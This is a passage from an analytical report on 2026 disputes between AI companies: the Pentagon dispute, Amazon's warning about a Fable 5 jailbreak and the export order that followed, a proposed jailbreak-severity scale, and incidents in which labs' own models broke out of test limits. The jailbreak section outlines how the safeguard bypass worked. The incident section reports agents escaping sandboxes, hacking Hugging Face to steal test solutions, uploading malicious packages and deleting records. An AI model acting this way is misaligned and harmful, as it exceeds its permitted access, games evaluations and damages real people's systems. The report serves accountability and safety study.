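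The government also used Amodei's leaked memo criticising OpenAI to defend the designation in court, although nothing suggested that officials had known about the memo when they made their decision. An executive who criticises a rival in a message to staff now risks a government customer using it in court.

Competitors had reason to support Anthropic in this dispute, since the government could treat them the same way next. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

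### What happened to the companies' customers

Claude's use increased after both the Super Bowl campaign and the Pentagon dispute. CNBC reported figures from the bank BNP Paribas for the period after the campaign, and TechCrunch reported estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps, for the period after the dispute.

| Event | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl, 8 February | Claude's daily active users | +11% | BNP Paribas |
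| Super Bowl, 8 February | ChatGPT's daily active users | +2.7% | BNP Paribas |
| Saturday after OpenAI's deal, 28 February | US downloads of Claude's app | +51% on the previous day | Sensor Tower |
| Saturday after OpenAI's deal, 28 February | US downloads of ChatGPT's app | −13% on the previous day | Sensor Tower |
| Saturday after OpenAI's deal, 28 February | US removals of ChatGPT's app | +295% on the previous day | Sensor Tower |

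Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. Some X and Reddit users urged others to delete ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*, and protesters planned a demonstration outside OpenAI's office.

These percentages can exaggerate the effect. A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people removed ChatGPT as on the previous day. If one user in 1,000 normally removes it each day, the rise amounts to about three more per 1,000. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users worldwide, and some of the people who removed it may have reinstalled it later. The Super Bowl figures may partly reflect Anthropic's launch of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, three days before the game.

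Business spending is a better guide to lasting change. Ramp, a corporate card company, counts how many of its American business customers pay for each developer's products. The share paying Anthropic rose from about 4% in early 2025 to 24% in February 2026 and 34% in April, when it passed OpenAI's 32%.

But most of this growth came before the Pentagon dispute became a public crisis. Anthropic's share rose by 4.9 percentage points in February, 6.2 in March and 3.8 in April. If the dispute had won it many business customers, growth should have been clearly faster after February. Instead, it averaged 5 points a month in March and April, almost the same as in February. Anthropic's popular coding tool more likely explains the trend. The figures may not hold for the whole economy because Ramp's customers include many technology companies. They also show only whether a business pays a developer,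 not how much.

The dispute also put some of Anthropic's business at risk. Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It made that estimate itself while seeking urgent relief, and the court described the financial risk as "relatively contained".

Download and payment data do not show why people switched. Researchers could ask new Claude users whether they had seen the commercials, objected to the Pentagon deal or wanted a better model, but some users would probably give a more principled reason than the real one.

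### Are rivals useful critics?

Competitors identified real faults in two of the four disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic researchers were right about xAI's missing card, and in the Pentagon dispute each company found a weakness in the other's terms. In the advertising dispute, Anthropic correctly told viewers that advertising was coming but misrepresented how it would look. In the Mythos dispute, Altman attacked Anthropic's motive, but the British tests supported Anthropic's warning. The critics were least reliable about the other company's intentions.

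These criticisms required less expertise than people assume when they argue that rivals make good critics. Anyone could see that Grok 4 had no system card or read OpenAI's advertising plans. Inside knowledge mattered more in the Pentagon dispute. Amodei had spent months negotiating over similar language, so he knew what the Pentagon wanted and which phrases would allow it.

Competition gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's products, but also a reason to allege faults that may not exist. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a product has a serious fault, and that a rival would criticise it 90% of the time if the fault is real and 60% of the time if it is not. Hearing the criticism should raise the estimated chance of a fault only to 60%. A fault report from an independent tester that flags 80% of faulty products and 10% of sound ones would raise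 it to 89%. A rival's criticism is therefore most useful when it points to evidence that others can check.

Companies also have little reason to publicize faults they share with their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic gain little from telling customers about a weakness common to ChatGPT and Claude, so competition is unlikely to expose problems that affect the whole industry.

### Do such attacks make people ignore warnings?

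When Altman called the Mythos warning marketing, he gave listeners a reason to doubt later warnings from any company, including his own. Repeated false warnings can do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. Residents there could see for themselves that many warnings had been wrong, but a rival that dismisses a warning may create the same doubt even when the warning was correct.

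AI companies had given people some cause for scepticism before this dispute. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, citing possible misuse, and many researchers thought it was exaggerating the danger. In 2023 Altman signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After a man threw a petrol bomb at his house in April 2026, Altman asked people to lower the temperature of the debate about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* asked who had raised it. The column's author is engaged to an Anthropic employee.

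Officials do not seem to have dismissed all such warnings as marketing. Two months after Altman's remark, the US government wanted to assess GPT-5.6 before its public release. The government can test a model before deciding whom to believe, but most members of the public cannot, so they may struggle to tell one company's true warning from another's false one.

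## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 and the US export order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised the problem with senior officials. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

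The US government issued the order under its export control powers, which let it require a licence before technology passes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can trace a company's warning about a competitor's model to a government decision.

### Project Glasswing and the June executive order

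Anthropic released Mythos in April only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could first find and repair flaws in their own systems. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the 12 launch partners were American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies, and later began to admit organisations abroad.

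On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences.

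There had been disagreement over how long the government's early access should last. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The White House had abruptly postponed signing that draft, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

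Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, before the framework existed, but officials had probably already examined the model. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, reprinted from the Financial Times, cites people close to the matter who said Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

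Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against hacking requests and offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### From launch to restored access

The formal steps are well documented in public statements by Anthropic and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and in letters that journalists obtained, such as the one quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Accounts of the phone calls come almost entirely from unnamed people, many of them close to one side. The fullest accounts are in Herrera and Nolan's article and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

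| Date and Eastern time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | On the record: Anthropic |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find the bypass and tell Anthropic | Anthropic confirms the finding; unnamed sources describe the early notice |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Unnamed sources: Herrera and Nolan |
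| 11–12 June | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources: Axios |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Unnamed source at Anthropic: Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter | On the record: Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | On the record, though the time comes from press reports |
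| 26 June | Lutnick lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 | Letter: Semafor |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | On the record: Lutnick and Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | On the record: Anthropic |

Press accounts differ on some details. The Financial Times dated Jassy's conversation with officials to Friday 12 June, a day later than Fortune did. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, whereas Axios and Fortune put the deadline before the letter. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump himself approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

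Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

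The order's legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies and on a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Lutnick assumed he already had power over remote access, which a bill in Congress would grant.

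Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, Herrera and Nolan reported. After further talks, Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 for selected American institutions, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, when Lutnick withdrew the order he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a technology reaches the wrong hands.

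### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

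Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris described an experiment on software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused a request, they presented the task as ordinary defensive work and did several more steps by hand. Moussouris thought the model had done what defenders need, and would not call this a bypass.

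Other specialists were also sceptical. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said the information in the report was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Moussouris says colleagues who supported the letter had not read Amazon's paper, which makes the letter weaker evidence about the bypass.

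The administration disagreed. David Sacks, a White House adviser and Trump's former AI czar, argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In this view, only the safeguards separated a public product from the full hacking ability of Mythos.

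Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about how far the method could go. If weaker models can find the same flaws, the flaws were easy targets, and finding them does not show whether the method would work on harder ones. To settle the question, someone would need to try the method on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its public account does not describe such a trial. The government has published no evidence that the method did more.

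The bypass therefore looks minor on the public evidence. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the original and the improved safeguards and, in Anthropic's summary, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Fable 5 did have other weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Fable 5's system card as reporting that Britain's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

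### Did Anthropic refuse a reasonable request?

Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and said the government had acted reluctantly. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of discussion, and that Bessent had told Amodei directly he was making a bad decision.

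A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Anthropic said publicly that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. However, Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic about the finding first, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

The two accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and that Anthropic kept them online until it received a legal order. Whether that was unreasonable depends on which part of the request one considers. Anthropic could not have repaired the safeguards in 90 minutes. Security experts told the Financial Times that such a repair would take weeks, and Anthropic announced one 18 days later. Anthropic was able to withdraw the models, however, and did so within five hours of receiving the letter.

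Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if officials applied that standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. This argument is strong against a permanent rule but weaker against a pause of a day or two while both sides studied the report. The government could easily have made its request more reasonable by showing Anthropic written evidence before the deadline.

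Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Two days before the order, Amodei called for compulsory testing by independent experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic wanted a transparent process set out in law, but the government sent it a private letter instead.

### Why Amazon went to the government

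Amazon has never publicly described what Jassy told officials. Its spokesperson said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share the details. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report published by Arab News, therefore relies on a person familiar with the matter.

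Amazon's statement implies that it was doing its duty as a cloud provider. It runs computers for many businesses and public bodies, which suffer when attackers get better tools. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, as security researchers normally do when they find a flaw. But the model had been out for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left Anthropic little time to respond.

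A more cynical explanation is that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor, since a government ban on Claude's newest models could send customers to Amazon's own. But Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by then and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If Amazon owned about 15% of the company, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost it roughly $1.4 billion. Amazon also lost a model it sold through its cloud, as well as its access to Mythos as a Glasswing partner. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that some colleagues joked the company had "snitched", while others regretted never having used Fable 5.

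These losses are evidence against deliberate sabotage only if Jassy expected a shutdown. If he expected Anthropic to fix the problem quietly, he risked little, but the warning would also have done little to help Amazon's own models.

Two sources familiar with Amazon gave Fortune a third explanation, that the warning grew out of a remark Jassy made about the bypass on a call Amazon and the White House had already scheduled on another subject. They said officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and that when he did, he stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. The Financial Times was also told that his concerns extended beyond Anthropic. If so, the government responded to a general warning by acting against one company.

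People close to Amazon have an obvious reason to make its role look accidental. According to Axios, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, which sounds more deliberate than a passing remark. Both versions could be true if the call came before the report. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration, even if he did not foresee the order.

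A genuine security concern that officials escalated fits the evidence better than an attack on a competitor does, and it is also consistent with Amazon's finances. Confidence in this explanation can only be moderate because nobody who took part in the calls has described them on the record.

The five or more other companies that called could have had different motives. Nobody has publicly identified them or said what they reported. A company that competed with Anthropic and owned none of its shares would have had much more to gain than Amazon did.

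### Other reasons for the order

The government denies that Jassy's call decided the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

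Officials had been worried for weeks about who could use Mythos. The Washington Post reported that they had approved a list from Anthropic of 111 organisations that would get access, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that about 50 more organisations had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off access for the company that officials asked about.

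According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that Amazon's finding was the last straw, but notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post. Because of that ownership, a Post story that shifts responsibility away from Amazon deserves some extra caution.

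The scope of the order gives this account independent support. Concern about foreign access to Mythos would explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. A hole in Fable 5's safeguards does not easily explain this, because Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The partial approval of 26 June also fits, because it covered American institutions and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that controls remained for every organisation the administration had not approved. However, the department could have restricted both simply because they are the same underlying model.

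Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the subject in its conversations about the jailbreak.

Hostility from the Pentagon dispute may also have played a part. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of his department. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Sacks denied any connection. The government lifted the order in less than three weeks, which suggests that the administration as a whole was not trying to put Anthropic out of business, whatever some officials felt about the company.

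Amazon's report therefore probably had more effect on when the government acted than on whether officials wanted to act. It gave them a specific, recent failure to cite. Without the report, the NSA might have won the argument later, or the voluntary framework might have taken over first.

### What Anthropic changed

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

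The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic already blocked many harmless requests to leave a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. A narrow jailbreak may get through part of that margin without reaching anything harmful, and Anthropic put Amazon's finding in this category. A universal jailbreak would be much worse because it would unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

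Even an accurate classifier can raise many false alarms, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic has not published the real figures.

Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked it, but the extra false alarms made the model worse for defenders, as Moussouris had predicted. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

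Anthropic also promised that when a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help officials test them. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its reports on criminal misuse before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. It also promised to join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump's June order called for. The White House had launched the clearinghouse by mid-July, according to a post by Moussouris.

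Officials will therefore learn more about Anthropic's models, but Anthropic made these promises while the government could switch off its best products. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence rules again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could also have hindered Anthropic's plan to sell shares.

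Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the precedent could discourage developers from being transparent with the government about their models. Before reporting a jailbreak of its own model, a developer now has to consider that officials may respond with a ban. But a developer that expects a competitor to report the jailbreak has a reason to report it first.

Anthropic opened a channel for outside researchers to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the channel unusually transparent, but notes that Anthropic does not pay for reports and that the channel excludes other dangers, such as biological weapons. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their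 reporting programmes altogether.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued about whether a jailbreak was serious without a common way to measure seriousness. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In July, Anthropic published an early version with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
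- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Assessors add up the scores to get a level from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the final level if the formula underestimates a danger, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign level 0.

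Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner now detects it.

By Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding, the bypass added no capability, so it would be at level 0. Anthropic had in effect made its main argument against the order the first step of the scale. The scale also shares a weakness with Meta's and Microsoft's safety frameworks. A competitor's careless release would lower the score of a Claude jailbreak even though Claude had not changed.

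The wider industry later took up the project, and in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The Forum's proposal resembles Anthropic's draft, but it does not require the government to accept a company's score.

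### Whether customers moved to competitors

No published figures appear to show customers leaving Anthropic because of the order. The most concrete reaction came from Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, which sued the government to overturn the order. Mayer Brown reports that the company argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers.

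Businesses were unlikely to move to OpenAI in large numbers right away. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. OpenAI also had no newer public model to offer them during the shutdown, because it didn't release GPT-5.6 to the public until eight days after Fable 5 returned.

The shutdown may have done more damage to foreign confidence in American AI as a whole. In Britain, MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Customers who act on that worry would look for a supplier outside the United States, which would not help OpenAI or Amazon.

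### Why the government left comparable models alone

OpenAI's models stayed on the market even though, according to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Helen Toner said the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to CNAS.

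An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This distinction is coherent, because a bypass matters more in a more capable model, whatever people have obtained through it so far. But it justifies treating Fable 5 differently only if the bypass led towards the abilities that set Mythos apart, and neither Amazon nor the government has shown publicly that it did.

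The treatment of GPT-5.6 partly supports the official explanation. OpenAI limited the model's first release at the government's request, so the government also sought restrictions on a more powerful model from a company on better terms with the administration. But OpenAI agreed to a limited launch, whereas Anthropic lost a product it had already released. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused. A person familiar with the Fable decision told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House", and called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

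Later tests suggest that weak safeguards were a bigger problem at other companies. In July the research group FAR.AI found that it could break the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 held, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the test is weak evidence about the version that Amazon attacked.

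### How officials could check a competitor's report

The Commerce Department did not formally consult other agencies before it sent the letter. Kessler said the law did not require it to, and that assessing models was CAISI's job. Members of Congress objected to both the process and the result. In a letter dated 18 June, House members questioned what this new use of export controls meant for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

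CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent procedure for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak and try variants, then test it on models from several companies. Next they would grade its severity by how widely it works, whether it keeps working through long tasks, what it unlocks and how easily others could obtain it. Depending on the grade, the government could ask for a repair, allow access only to users who had proved their identity or, in the worst cases, take the model offline.

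Testing across models is especially important when a competitor reports a weakness, because an accurate report can still mislead if it omits that other products have the same weakness. Officials could have tried the bypass on GPT-5.5 and on Amazon's own models. They could also have required Amazon to declare its competing products and its shares in Anthropic. The finding would be just as true, but officials would know what the report might have left out.

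A truly dangerous jailbreak may not leave time for a full assessment, but a first comparison is much quicker. Anthropic had matched the reported behaviour on GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June, so CAISI could probably have done so within a day of receiving the same report. If officials feared an attack in the meantime, they could have ordered a suspension of a few days that would lapse unless the tests confirmed the danger.

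## Incidents that companies reported about their own models

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own models had used other people's computers or websites without permission. Most of the serious cases happened during hacking tests, in which developers switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible, as Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had done it.

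OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, in which models try to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Both models had been adjusted to refuse fewer hacking requests. Their sandbox had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to escape the sandbox. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with internet access. From there, they looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face and broke into the company's servers to get them.

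OpenAI says its security team noticed the activity internally. But Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack by the time the two companies made contact. After 16 July, OpenAI could have withheld only its own role in the attack. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on other services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data.

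A fuller and less flattering account came on 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble, as the title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates. It also found that training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, because agents in one run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

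### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's statement two days earlier, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which means breaking into a computer to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment run by Anthropic's partner Irregular left the connection open.

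- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
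- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report but called its own incidents "quite different". It said that Claude had used an open connection instead of breaking out of a sandbox, that the cause was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that its newest model had stopped on its own. Anthropic based this favourable comparison with a competitor on one week's work, and further study contradicted parts of it.

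In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. The September assessment also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July report had left out.

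Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure helped the affected organisations, which needed to secure their systems, but it also left the public with an account that was too favourable to Anthropic for almost six weeks.

The September assessment added a fourth incident. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further cases as serious as these four.

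Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access for the test, which it no longer does by default.

### OpenAI's two pauses

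OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of the then-unreleased Astra. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it expanded its monitoring. Citing the BBC, tbreak reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it completed smaller ones. OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September.

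The second pause began on 20 September, after another escape. An agent looking up information in a sandbox tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. According to the newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI said that its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The kill switch meant to stop the model failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

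This time OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and its business services continued as normal. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one. In its November rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said that the pause had ended on 1 October, that frontier training now ran without live internet access, and that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

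On 25 September, OpenAI announced the second pause and disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It had found no access to accounts or non-public information. Transluce, an independent research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a simple, unsuccessful hack of an Education Department website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce had come across traces of the agents on the open web and told OpenAI about them. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and several states' websites, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

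Three days later, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that over the summer the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic first described the pauses. OpenAI had announced its own pauses two weeks earlier. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced anything similar.

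### Visa applications and a false police tip

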